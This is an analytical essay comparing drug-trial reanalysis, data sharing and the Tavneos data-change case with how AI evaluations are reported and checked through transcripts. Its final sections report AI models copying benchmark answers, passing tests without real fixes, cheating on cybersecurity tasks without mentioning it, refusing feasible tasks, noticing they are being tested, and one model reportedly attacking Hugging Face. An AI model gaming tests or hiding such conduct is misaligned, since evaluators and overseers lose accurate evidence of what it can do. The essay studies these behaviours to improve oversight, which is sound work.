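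Newer work has not shown how often reanalyses change a trial's conclusion. Taherifard and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the further papers based on Johnson & Johnson's trials pooled data from several sources. They measured how often other researchers cited these papers, but not whether any of the papers changed a trial's conclusion.

### Why famous cases give the wrong rate

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trials have badly misleading articles. Critics read widely, pick the 20 trials that worry them most, and are right about 15. Anyone who generalized from these reanalyses would conclude that 75% of trials have badly misleading articles, when the true figure is 5%. The critics reasonably chose trials they already suspected, so their success rate overstates how common misleading articles are.

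Most of the well-known reanalyses began with a suspected problem. RIAT exists to correct trials that someone already believes were misreported or abandoned. Medtronic released its data after a Senate inquiry, and the Tamiflu reviewers began looking for the full reports after a reader spotted a weakness in the evidence. Reanalyses that overturn the original result are also more likely to be published, which skews the sample further.

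The famous cases still show which faults occur and which records are needed to detect them. They also show that a single misleading article can do a lot of damage when millions of people take the drug. Regulators should use these cases to decide where to look first, but the cases don't indicate how much a doctor should trust an ordinary article about a drug that nobody has questioned.

### Changes to efficacy, harms and interpretation

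The rate also depends on what counts as a change, and the three kinds have different causes.

Estimates of a drug's benefit seldom change when someone repeats the planned analysis of a published trial, but they do change when missing trials come to light, as with reboxetine, or when the article has replaced the planned outcomes, as with paroxetine. Eyding and colleagues cite a comparison with FDA reviews in which published trials of antidepressants overstated the benefit by 32% on average, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The overstatement may be greater for antidepressants than for most medicines. Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012), in *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, added unpublished FDA data to 41 pooled estimates of benefit for a range of drugs. Nineteen became smaller, nineteen larger, and three stayed the same.

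Reporting of harms is more prone to error, because authors have more freedom in selecting and grouping them and because the most important events are often rare. A recent example is the RIAT reanalysis of TADS, a trial that compared fluoxetine, cognitive behavioural therapy, both together and a placebo pill in 439 depressed adolescents. The University of Adelaide's *Adolescent drug trial reanalysed* (2025) reports that other papers had cited the original article, which favoured the combination, more than 1,900 times. The reanalysis found more harm in the groups taking fluoxetine than the original team had reported, including 11 unreported suicide-related events, according to a passage quoted by Mad in America. Like STAR\*D, TADS was an NIMH trial, so public funding does not guarantee complete reporting of harms. But Jon Jureidini, who had helped reanalyse Study 329, also worked on the TADS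 reanalysis, and the trial was again not chosen at random.

Some reanalyses change only the interpretation. In the survey by Ebrahim and colleagues, four reanalyses changed the direction of the treatment effect, two its size and four its statistical significance. At most ten reanalyses made these changes, so at least three of the 13 that reached new interpretations made none of them. The disagreement over rhBMP-2 was partly about interpretation, since both teams had similar estimates but differed over how to group the patients and how much weight to give an uncertain risk. Access to the data matters less in such disputes than in others. The 2006 article stated the assumption behind the 67% remission rate in its results section, so any reader could have challenged it 17 years before the reanalysis appeared.

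## Objections to data sharing and the limits of reanalysis

Companies and trial investigators have given serious reasons for keeping patient-level data from outsiders. Someone might recognise a patient, competitors might profit, a careless or hostile analyst might cause a false alarm, and the people who ran the trial might lose the chance to publish from it. Reanalysis is also limited by the dataset it starts from. If someone changed the records before the sponsor shared them, the new analysis uses the changed records, as the case of the drug Tavneos shows.

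### How likely someone is to recognise a patient

Removing names from a dataset doesn't make it anonymous, because a neighbour or employer may recognise a participant from their age, sex, country and illness. Anonymisation specialists measure the risk of re-identification as one divided by the number of people who share the same identifying traits. If five participants match what a neighbour knows, the neighbour has a one in five chance of picking the right one, a risk of 0.2.

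EMA and Health Canada both use 0.09 as the highest acceptable risk of re-identifying a patient from the reports they publish. This is about one in eleven, so in practice each patient has to look the same as at least ten others. If the woman who took the overdose in the invented painkiller trial is 43 and lives in Denmark, the sponsor can describe her age and country less precisely until enough people match the description.

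| What the published record shows | Matching participants | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 43, Denmark | 2 | 0.50 |
| Woman, 40 to 49, Denmark | 8 | 0.125 |
| Woman, 40 to 49, northern Europe | 20 | 0.05 |

Only the last version passes. The calculation assumes that the neighbour already knows she was in the trial. If the neighbour doesn't know this, she could also be confused with people outside the trial, so the risk is lower.

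It also assumes that somebody will try to identify her. That is sensible for a document anyone can download, but a researcher who has signed an agreement and works on a monitored system is less likely to try. If the chance of an attempt were one in two, the middle row's risk would fall to about 0.06 and the sponsor could leave "Denmark" in. Controlled access can therefore give researchers more detailed data than publication can, as Stolk and Huiskes-Berends (2024) point out in *A landscape analysis for responsible transparency and clinical data disclosure*.

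Few studies have tested whether the threshold works. In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report anonymized under EMA Policy 0070 and Health Canada Regulations*, Branson, Good and colleagues (2020) had investigators try to identify 500 American patients from the report of an eye-drop trial. The investigators found six possible matches, all with low confidence, after about 24 hours of work on each. Even if all six were right, that would be 1.2% of the patients. An earlier review by El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found much higher success rates, but mostly in small datasets not anonymised to a recognised standard.

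One eye-drop trial can't settle the matter, because its patients had a common, minor problem. Patients in a trial of a rare disease or of suicidal teenagers would be easier to recognise and could suffer more harm if they were exposed. Branson and colleagues' investigators also found social media and death records the most useful sources, and both will contain more about some patients than others. Still, the results suggest that privacy concerns justify careful anonymisation and controlled access to the most detailed records, but are a poor reason to withhold everything.

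### What anonymisation costs the analyst

The details that identify a patient are often the ones that explain what happened to her. For example, if a local newspaper reported a patient's overdose, the investigator's description of the overdose could identify her even if her age and country were kept vague, so the sponsor may have to delete the description.

Sponsors can disguise calendar dates by replacing each one with the number of days since the patient joined the trial, which preserves the order of events and the gaps between them. An analyst could still see that a patient in Study 329 attempted suicide three days after stopping paroxetine. But the analyst could no longer check whether an influenza patient fell ill at the height of the season, or whether a clinic recorded an implausible number of visits on a public holiday, which can indicate invented data.

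Images are even harder to anonymise, because a head scan includes the shape of the face. Vivli described images as a key obstacle in 2025 and has been working with its members on ways to anonymise them.

How much these losses matter depends on the question. Recalculating the average fall in a pain score hardly requires exact ages or descriptions of events. But an analyst who wants to recode harms needs the investigators' original wording, and should usually look for it in a secure system rather than a public file.

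### What commercial harm companies have shown

Drug companies say disclosure could discourage investment. In 2013 the main European and American industry bodies, EFPIA and PhRMA, adopted joint principles under which companies would share data in ways that "maintain incentives for investment in biomedical research". In a report funded by the two bodies, Stolk and Huiskes-Berends treat those principles as a milestone in data sharing.

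A company may spend years finding out which dose works, which patients to enrol and which outcomes will persuade a regulator. A competitor that reads the full clinical study report could avoid the same mistakes and run a cheaper trial, but it would still have to run one. For several years after approval, European and American law also stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trials to get their own products approved.

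There is much less evidence of actual losses. In the court cases over their muscular dystrophy drugs, neither PTC nor Sarepta had to show that a competitor had used a trial report to take business from it. Competitors' many requests to EMA suggest that the reports are useful to them, but don't show how much the original company loses.

The argument is also weaker for old trials. It can't easily justify hiding the number of suicide attempts in a trial that ended twenty years ago.

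### How many answers one trial can give

Companies and trialists also worry that outsiders will keep trying analyses until one gives the answer they want. This is easy to do. Suppose the painkiller trial measured pain with two questionnaires at three visits. An analyst can include everyone or only those who finished treatment, fill in missing scores in two ways, and report the average improvement, the share who improved by 30% or the share who improved by half. These choices alone produce 72 results (2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3) for the single question of whether the drug relieves pain.

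A single trial can produce many different results for the same outcome. Mayo-Wilson, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking by trialists and meta-analysts can drive conclusions about intervention efficacy*, collected articles, clinical study reports and patient-level data for 21 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain and seven of quetiapine for bipolar depression. A reviewer doing a meta-analysis could have chosen from 68 results for pain intensity in one gabapentin trial and 98 for depression in one quetiapine trial.

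The team then chose one result from each trial, first to make the drug look as effective as possible, then as ineffective as possible. With the favourable choices, gabapentin reduced pain by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.63), a worthwhile effect. With the unfavourable ones, the reduction was 0.06, with an interval from 0.24 better to 0.12 worse, so the drug appeared not to work. For quetiapine, the benefit was 0.55 with the favourable choices and 0.26 with the unfavourable ones. An honest analyst would usually get a result between these extremes.

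Clinical study reports and patient-level data contain more results than other sources, so an outsider with access to them has more opportunity to cherry-pick. But the sponsor has the same opportunity, and used it in Study 329. If the data stay secret, only the sponsor, which has the most money at stake, can choose which results to report.

Registering a plan before opening the data removes much of the analyst's freedom to choose among analyses, because the plan names one scale, one time point and one way of handling missing scores. Readers can then see any departure from it. A reanalyst's plan is a weaker safeguard than a trialist's, however, because the reanalyst has usually read the published results and may know which choices will change them. Following the trial's original protocol, as RIAT requires, avoids most of this problem. Under any plan, coders must still judge whether "took 20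 painkillers, very low" describes a suicide attempt.

The fear of false alarms also has a precedent in the 2007 rosiglitazone analysis, which used only summary data. When Wallach and colleagues later analyzed patient-level data for many of the trials, they estimated a smaller and uncertain increase in heart attacks, so more access would have helped the company in that case.

### Who should use the data first

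Academic trialists have a different complaint. They may spend a decade designing a trial, raising money and recruiting patients, and they expect to write a series of papers from it. If the data become available with the first paper, researchers who did none of this work could publish the second.

In January 2016, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include most of the leading journals, proposed requiring authors to share the patient-level data behind their results within six months of publication. The next day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Data Sharing*, an editorial by two of its editors, Longo and Drazen. They reported that some researchers worried "research parasites" would take over, using other people's data for their own ends or even to try to disprove the original findings. Many scientists were offended, since trying to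 disprove findings is a normal part of science, and Drazen soon wrote that the journal supported sharing.

In August the same journal published *Toward Fairness in Data Sharing*, a counter-proposal from nearly 300 trialists. They wanted exclusive use of their data for at least two years after publishing the main paper, plus six months for every year the trial had taken, up to five years in total. Data from a four-year trial would therefore be withheld for four years. They also wanted outside researchers to pay towards the cost of the trial and of preparing the data.

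The ICMJE dropped the sharing requirement, so the trialists mostly got what they wanted. Since 2018 its journals have required only a statement of whether and how the authors will share data. Trials that began enrolling from 2019 also need a sharing plan in their registration, but authors can comply by stating that they won't share any data.

There is a good case for giving trialists some time to pursue new questions with their data before sharing it, because fewer people will run trials if they get nothing from them. That case doesn't extend to checking a paper they have already published. Reanalysing the main result doesn't take any later papers from them, and doctors may start acting on that result the week it is published. There is also little sign that outsiders crowd out the original teams. In Taherifard and colleagues' study, the trials' own investigators wrote most of the further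 papers, although these were company trials and the finding may not apply to academic ones.

### Tavneos and the first database lock

These arguments all assume that the data are worth having. Before analysing a trial, the sponsor "locks" the database so that nobody can edit it, and only then unblinds the trial. Anyone who later receives the data relies on the sponsor having followed that order.

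Tavneos (avacopan) is a drug for ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels. Its maker, ChemoCentryx, based its application for US approval on a single large trial, ADVOCATE, which randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or a course of the steroid prednisone. A committee that did not know which treatment each patient was receiving decided whether the patient was in remission. The FDA had told the company in 2016 that it would consider approval only if avacopan was better than prednisone at keeping patients in remission to week 52.

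According to an FDA notice in the Federal Register (2026), the contractor running the trial database locked and unblinded it on 5 November 2019. Three days later, ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer learned that avacopan had not done significantly better at week 52 (P = 0.1025). The notice says he asked the company's head of biostatistics to have the figures verified, writing, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here."

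The contractor checked the committee's decisions against the paper forms and found nothing wrong. The two men then searched the unblinded data themselves. In one search, they looked for patients without active disease whom the committee had classed as not in remission, apparently because the patients had taken steroids. That search could only add successes, since it excluded everyone already counted as one. They ended up with nine patients, six on avacopan and three on prednisone.

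Before sending these nine cases back, they had a statistician calculate what the result would be if five of the six avacopan patients changed to sustained remission and none of the three on prednisone did. Those five changes, affecting about 3% of the avacopan group, were enough to make the result significant. The committee's chair, who was still blinded, then reviewed the cases and made exactly those changes to the week-52 outcome. The database was unlocked for this purpose and locked again on 20 November.

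| Analysis of sustained remission at week 52 | Advantage of avacopan, percentage points (95% interval) | Two-sided P value |
|---|---|---|
| First lock, November 2019 | – | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, submitted to the FDA | 12.5 (2.6 to 22.3) | 0.0132 |
| New review by Duke University, 2026 | 9.8 (−0.3 to 19.9) | 0.056 |

The clinical study report gave 20 November as the date of the lock and did not mention the earlier one. It did disclose some "minor" errors in a different score, which the company had found after the lock. In December 2020 the FDA asked specifically about unblinding dates, because it was worried that someone had seen the results before settling the analysis plan. The company again mentioned only 20 November. The FDA approved the drug in October 2021 against the advice of its primary review team, which doubted the evidence even without knowing what the company had left out.

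The FDA learned of the first lock from a lawsuit. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for fraud in 2021, and in May 2025 their lawyers filed a report by an expert witness, Marc Walton, that described the changes. Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts and said it first heard of the changes through the same lawsuit (Amgen, 2026).

Amgen denies that anyone manipulated the data. In its July 2026 reply to the FDA, it argues that nobody altered any clinical measurements and that the committee's chair correctly applied the protocol's rules. One of the nine cases was a data-entry mistake. Amgen also notes that staff had noticed four of the nine in October 2019, before the unblinding. This is its best argument, but only two of those four were among the five patients whose changes produced the significant result. Correcting real errors still biases a trial if people who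 have seen the result decide which errors to look for. The committee's charter also prohibited changes after the database lock.

The new review by Duke, which Amgen commissioned, reclassified the whole trial without knowing which treatment each patient had received. It found avacopan at least as good as prednisone but narrowly failed to show that it was better. (Amgen reports a one-sided P value of 0.0282 against a threshold of 0.025, and the table shows double that value for comparison.) The drug may well work, and patients on it took much less steroid medication, which has serious side effects. But avacopan can damage the liver, and by March 2026 the FDA had linked it to 76 cases of liver injury, eight of them in patients who died.

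The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's article on 29 June 2026 at the request of two academic authors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*. The FDA had proposed in April to withdraw its approval of the drug, Tavneos (avacopan), and Amgen has asked for a hearing. Regulators elsewhere have gone further. EMA's *Tavneos* (2026) calls the trial data "incorrect and misleading", and the European Commission revoked the drug's authorisation on 4 August. The British regulator stopped supply to new patients on 1 September and intends to revoke approval next March (MHRA, 2026). In the most recent decision, Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* announces that the drug will leave the Canadian market, with supplies for existing patients until 22 May 2027.

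An outsider who had obtained the ADVOCATE dataset in 2022 and followed the analysis plan exactly would have got P = 0.0132 and declared the trial reproduced, as would a team using the methods of the reproducibility surveys. The protocol, the analysis plan and the study report would not have helped them detect a problem. With the completed patient forms, a team could have repeated the committee's work, as Duke did, and might have noticed that the advantage was less secure than it looked, but it still would not have known that there had been an earlier result.

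The history of changes was the record that mattered. Amgen says the trial's electronic database and master file documented every reclassification, so an inspector who asked for that history could have found it. Sponsors don't normally include it when they share data. A dated list of every database lock and unlock, with the main result at each, would fit on a page and reveal nothing about any patient.

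### Who pays for checking

Checking even honest and complete records takes a lot of time and money. Study 329 was a fairly small trial, yet the team that reanalyzed it read only a third of the patients' forms. At the same pace, reading all of them would have taken about 3,000 hours, or close to two years of full-time work for one person. Medtronic gave Yale $2.5 million for the project that produced the two reviews of its bone-growth protein.

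Simpler checks cost far less. Anyone with the protocol and the article can compare the planned outcomes with the reported ones in a day or two, and that was enough to show that Study 329 had failed. But research funders seldom pay for even this much work. They prefer new findings and have little evidence of what a check is worth. Stolk and Huiskes-Berends found that the data platforms mostly publish counts, such as the number of datasets or users, which are weak evidence of any effect on public health. Their own survey of researchers who had used shared data got nine replies.

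Funding for reanalysis therefore tends to come from people with a stake in the result. GSK paid for the re-examination of its rosiglitazone trial because the FDA required it to, and Roche funded the analysis that defended Tamiflu. In the Tavneos case, the shareholders' lawyers had both the legal power to obtain the company's internal records and a reason to pay an expert to examine them. YODA would have refused them the data because it rejects projects meant for lawsuits. The court dismissed the shareholders' case in August 2025, in an opinion that didn't mention the nine patients.

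## What AI evaluation reports omit and what transcripts reveal

AI developers, like drug companies, test their own products, keep the full records and publish a summary. The summary, called a system card, usually comes out with a new model. It gives the results of AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The full records are logs that software writes while a test runs. People who have read these logs have found passes in which the model had copied the answer and failures in which the test was broken.

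### How an AI evaluation runs

Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many now test agents, AI models that work through tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In each task, the agent must break into a practice system and find a secret string called the flag.

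| Step | In the Cybench test | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the flag | The task description |
| Prompt | Instructions to solve a cybersecurity task, with no mention of an evaluation | The exact wording |
| Tools | A command line and the programming language Python, in an isolated environment | Every command and its output |
| Attempts | 10 runs at each of 40 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run | A transcript of each run, with times, token counts and errors |
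| Grader | A check of the submitted string against the flag | The submission and whether it passed |
| Score | The share of the 400 runs that passed | The result and the settings |

A transcript is the step-by-step record of one run. It contains the prompt, what the model wrote, the tools it used and what they returned, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The evaluation log contains all the transcripts, along with the settings, errors and scores.

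Other benchmarks need more complicated graders. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real bugs from twelve Python projects, according to the research group Epoch AI. The model gets the bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The grader then runs software tests on the model's version.

AI evaluation records roughly match the layers of trial records. A system card resembles the journal article, with selected results and little about method. A full evaluation report, covering every test and its settings, would resemble the clinical study report, although AI has no established format like E3 for writing one. Transcripts resemble patient-level data, with one record per run. They also preserve the original wording, which in a trial often survives only on the case report form. Software records each step of a run as it happens, whereas trial data can depend on what a patient remembers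 or an investigator asks.

Repeating an AI evaluation also costs outsiders far less than repeating a clinical trial. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. But it also reports that some companies change the model behind a name without notice, so a later run may test a different model. In that case, the original transcripts are the only evidence of what the first model did.

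### What system cards leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of 28 items that developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most of the tests, two of the researchers judged the reports separately before all three resolved any differences, and they invited the developers to object. All three had helped write the checklist, so they already had a view on what developers should disclose.

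Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one developer, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met at all. No developer gave an example question, fully described how its staff had prompted and equipped the model, or stated what results would have changed its conclusions. OpenAI fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for any test were 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google.

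One case study shows how a test's format can change what its scores mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Those scores suggest that o3 was no more capable than o1, but on the harder version that the test's makers recommend, in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and the makers published their recommendation only after the o3 report. But readers of the report had no way of knowing that the easier version might hide a difference.

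Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. This comparison makes the results look more worrying than Google's chart did, although the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did.

Three reports from one spring are weak evidence about reporting in 2026, but newer audits have found similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The database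 draws partly on leaderboards, so it may lack settings that developers published elsewhere.

The same audit suggests that few people check developers' scores. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of them. None of the benchmark records linked to a plan registered in advance.

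*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in 2026 by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about training data contaminated with test material. It also found that the system card for these two newer models overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims, and that OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limitations.

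Agents built on these models often have no card of their own. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey that identified 13 highly autonomous agents. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. Independent evaluators also omit information. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

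### Passes that the model copied

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks and published every transcript. They used an AI tool to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks and checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online.

The most serious problem they found was in a benchmark of airline customer service. One of the agents they tested came from the benchmark's official code, and its instructions included real test questions as worked examples. The team had not noticed this from the scores and found it in the logs only after paying for the runs. It discarded all of that agent's results.

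A similar flaw affected SWE-bench Verified. The project code that models received sometimes included its later history, where a model could find the eventual bug fix. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to remove this history but missed some of it. They have since corrected the error.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for this and other kinds of cheating. It found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes to the code, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. So a loophole in a benchmark does not by itself show that a model's passes were invalid.

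CAISI found some successful cheating. On Cybench's 40 tasks, GPT-5 passed three times and o3 once by looking up published solutions. On 498 SWE-bench tasks, o3 twice consulted newer versions of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. Those five passes added one percentage point to o4-mini's score. Cheating was more of a problem on a private set of 15 cybersecurity tasks, where several models reached the required result without using the intended weakness. A person confirmed each of these cases, but the search may have missed others.

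Newer models have copied fixes much more often. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, audited runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The model had found the known fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and had taken it from the code's history in 9%. According to gmagazine, Cursor audited 731 runs and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. When Cursor blocked access to both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor also sells its own model, but that model's score fell further, by 20.7 points.

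If 63% of the passes were copied, the copied passes accounted for about 55 of the original 87.1 points. Blocking the routes to copying lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Counting every copied answer as a failure would have given a score of about 32%, far below the roughly 73% the model scored with the routes blocked.

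### Failures that were not the model's fault

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, the agent met at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The share of failures caused by these obstacles may be lower, because an agent can get around one and then fail for another reason.

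A model may also refuse a task that it could do. Dubois and colleagues investigated surprisingly low Cybench scores and found that agents had called key steps too dangerous or given up halfway. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, examined 6,390 transcripts and also found refusals, along with faulty tool use. One model had submitted a refusal as its answer on about 30% of its tasks. Counting refusals as failures in a test of dangerous abilities can make a model look safer than it is, because someone may later find a way past the refusals.

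### Recoding 60 passes in 100 runs

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts 100 coding tasks once each and passes 60. A reviewer then reads the transcripts and finds that the model copied a published answer in 15 of the 60 passes. In 10 of the 40 failures, the test environment lacked software the task required, so no model could have passed.

| How the reviewer counts them | Passes | Runs counted | Score |
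|---|---|---|---|
| As the grader scored them | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Copied answers as failures | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Copied answers as failures, broken runs left out | 45 | 90 | 50% |
| Copied answers and broken runs both left out | 45 | 75 | 60% |

The last row returns to 60% only because the two corrections happen to cancel out. That figure may also be too high, because if the model copied mainly when it was stuck, leaving out those runs removes the hardest tasks.

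It would be better to repair the environment, block access to the answers and rerun all 25 tasks. The new score would fall between 45% and 70%, depending on how many of them the model passed. If nobody can rerun the tasks, the reviewer should publish the counts so readers can see how much the score depends on the rule. A reviewer who chooses the rule after seeing the totals can steer the result, as with the suicidal events in Study 329.

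The choice made an even bigger difference in a real evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
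|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so the middle interval is very wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A system card that gave only one of these figures could have made the model look ordinary or extraordinary, depending on which figure it gave.

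### What transcripts cannot show

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists whether logs contain sufficient evidence as an open problem. Some or all of the model's reasoning can be missing, because developers sometimes give outsiders only a summary of it, or none. METR had the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

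Even complete written reasoning may not explain what a model did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The commands in a transcript are therefore better evidence of cheating than the model's account.

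The commands in a transcript can't show where a model learned something, however. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity run in which the model used a secret key without looking it up, apparently having memorised it from its training data. The human reviewer could not decide whether this was a flaw in the test or a fair use of public knowledge.

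A transcript may not reveal a poor grader either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed code changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and found many they would have rejected. Discovering this required reviewers who knew the projects and could judge the code itself.

Reviewers also cannot learn about unreleased runs from the transcripts they are given. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and its developer runs the whole test five times. The best of the five scores will be about 56% on average. If the developer publishes only the transcripts from that run, a reviewer could verify every pass and still overestimate the model. Even honest evaluators drop some runs. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their analysis, which is sensible if the software crashed but could hide failures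 if the model got stuck. Readers need a list of every run that was started so they can see which are missing, just as reviewers of drug trials need a register of trials.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Dubois and colleagues mention a small clue in a benchmark of harmful requests, where error messages showed the model a folder named "benchmark". METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its test environment. A transcript can show that a model wrote about being tested, but a model may notice a test without writing about it. The transcript also can't show what the model would have done if it had believed the task was real. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection.

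### How well AI systems read transcripts

Nobody can read all these records unaided. Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens on a single task. Spot checks take little effort, but CAISI points out that they can miss infrequent cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 20 random transcripts has an 82% chance of seeing no cheating.

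Evaluators therefore use other AI models as "scanners" that search transcripts for a particular problem. These can work very well when the problem is easy to define. Dubois and colleagues built one to classify refusals, and it matched the labels of one of the researchers on 99% of 400 transcripts. Independent readers might have agreed with it less often.

Mohl and colleagues tested scanners on a harder task. They wrote instructions for finding four kinds of flaw in a benchmark and gave them to two mid-range models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People then graded 742 of the results. The table shows the share of flawed transcripts each scanner flagged and the share of sound ones it did not flag.

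| Flaw | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: left alone | Sonnet 4.6: caught | Sonnet 4.6: left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model could get at the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

Several of these figures are very uncertain because true flaws were rare. The graders had also seen the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Current models are stronger and would probably do better, but some of the errors came from missing context. For instance, the scanners wrongly flagged nearly every transcript from one cybersecurity benchmark, probably because its tasks require the model to look for information it isn't supposed to have.

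When a flaw is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose the model could access the answer in 50 of 1,000 transcripts. At GPT-5.4's rates, the scanner would catch 35 of them but also flag 152 sound transcripts, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct. Recoding a score from those flags without checking them first would probably make it less accurate.

The scanners were still useful, because 187 flagged transcripts are much quicker to check than 1,000. They also found flaws in widely used benchmarks that random reading would probably have missed. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, some answers were in the files that the agents received.

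Finding no flaws in a set of transcripts is weaker evidence when a scanner checks them than when people read them. Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts takes about 75 clean transcripts if people read them, but about 120 if they are checked by a scanner that misses half the flaws.

A spreadsheet of scanner results can't replace the transcripts, because a person has to check the flags against them. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool for reviewing very long runs, which leaves a human reviewer to judge the agent's performance. If the original transcripts are deleted, the tool can still display its stored analysis, but not the passages the reviewer would need to check it.

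## Who can see AI evaluation records, and on what terms

AI developers mostly decide who else may read their evaluation records. Some share part of them with outside evaluators under contract. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models on the European market, receives samples from companies that have signed a code of practice. The public gets summaries and any transcripts that independent researchers publish from their own tests.

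### New tests and existing records

An outside evaluator can ask a developer for permission to run new tests on a model, or for the records of tests the developer has already run. New tests can uncover an ability the developer missed, but they are a poor check on a published score, because the developer may have used different tools, more attempts or an earlier version of the model. To check that score, the evaluator needs the developer's transcripts, though these can't reveal an ability nobody tested for.

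Most outside evaluators run new tests, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case in which they reviewed the company's own tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to find out what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and evaluation runs with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed its training process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The assessors did much the same job as a drug reviewer reading a clinical study report, although OpenAI had invited them.

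Existing records are also essential after an accident, because a new test can't show what the model did. When an OpenAI model got out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR read thousands of logs as part of the investigation, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

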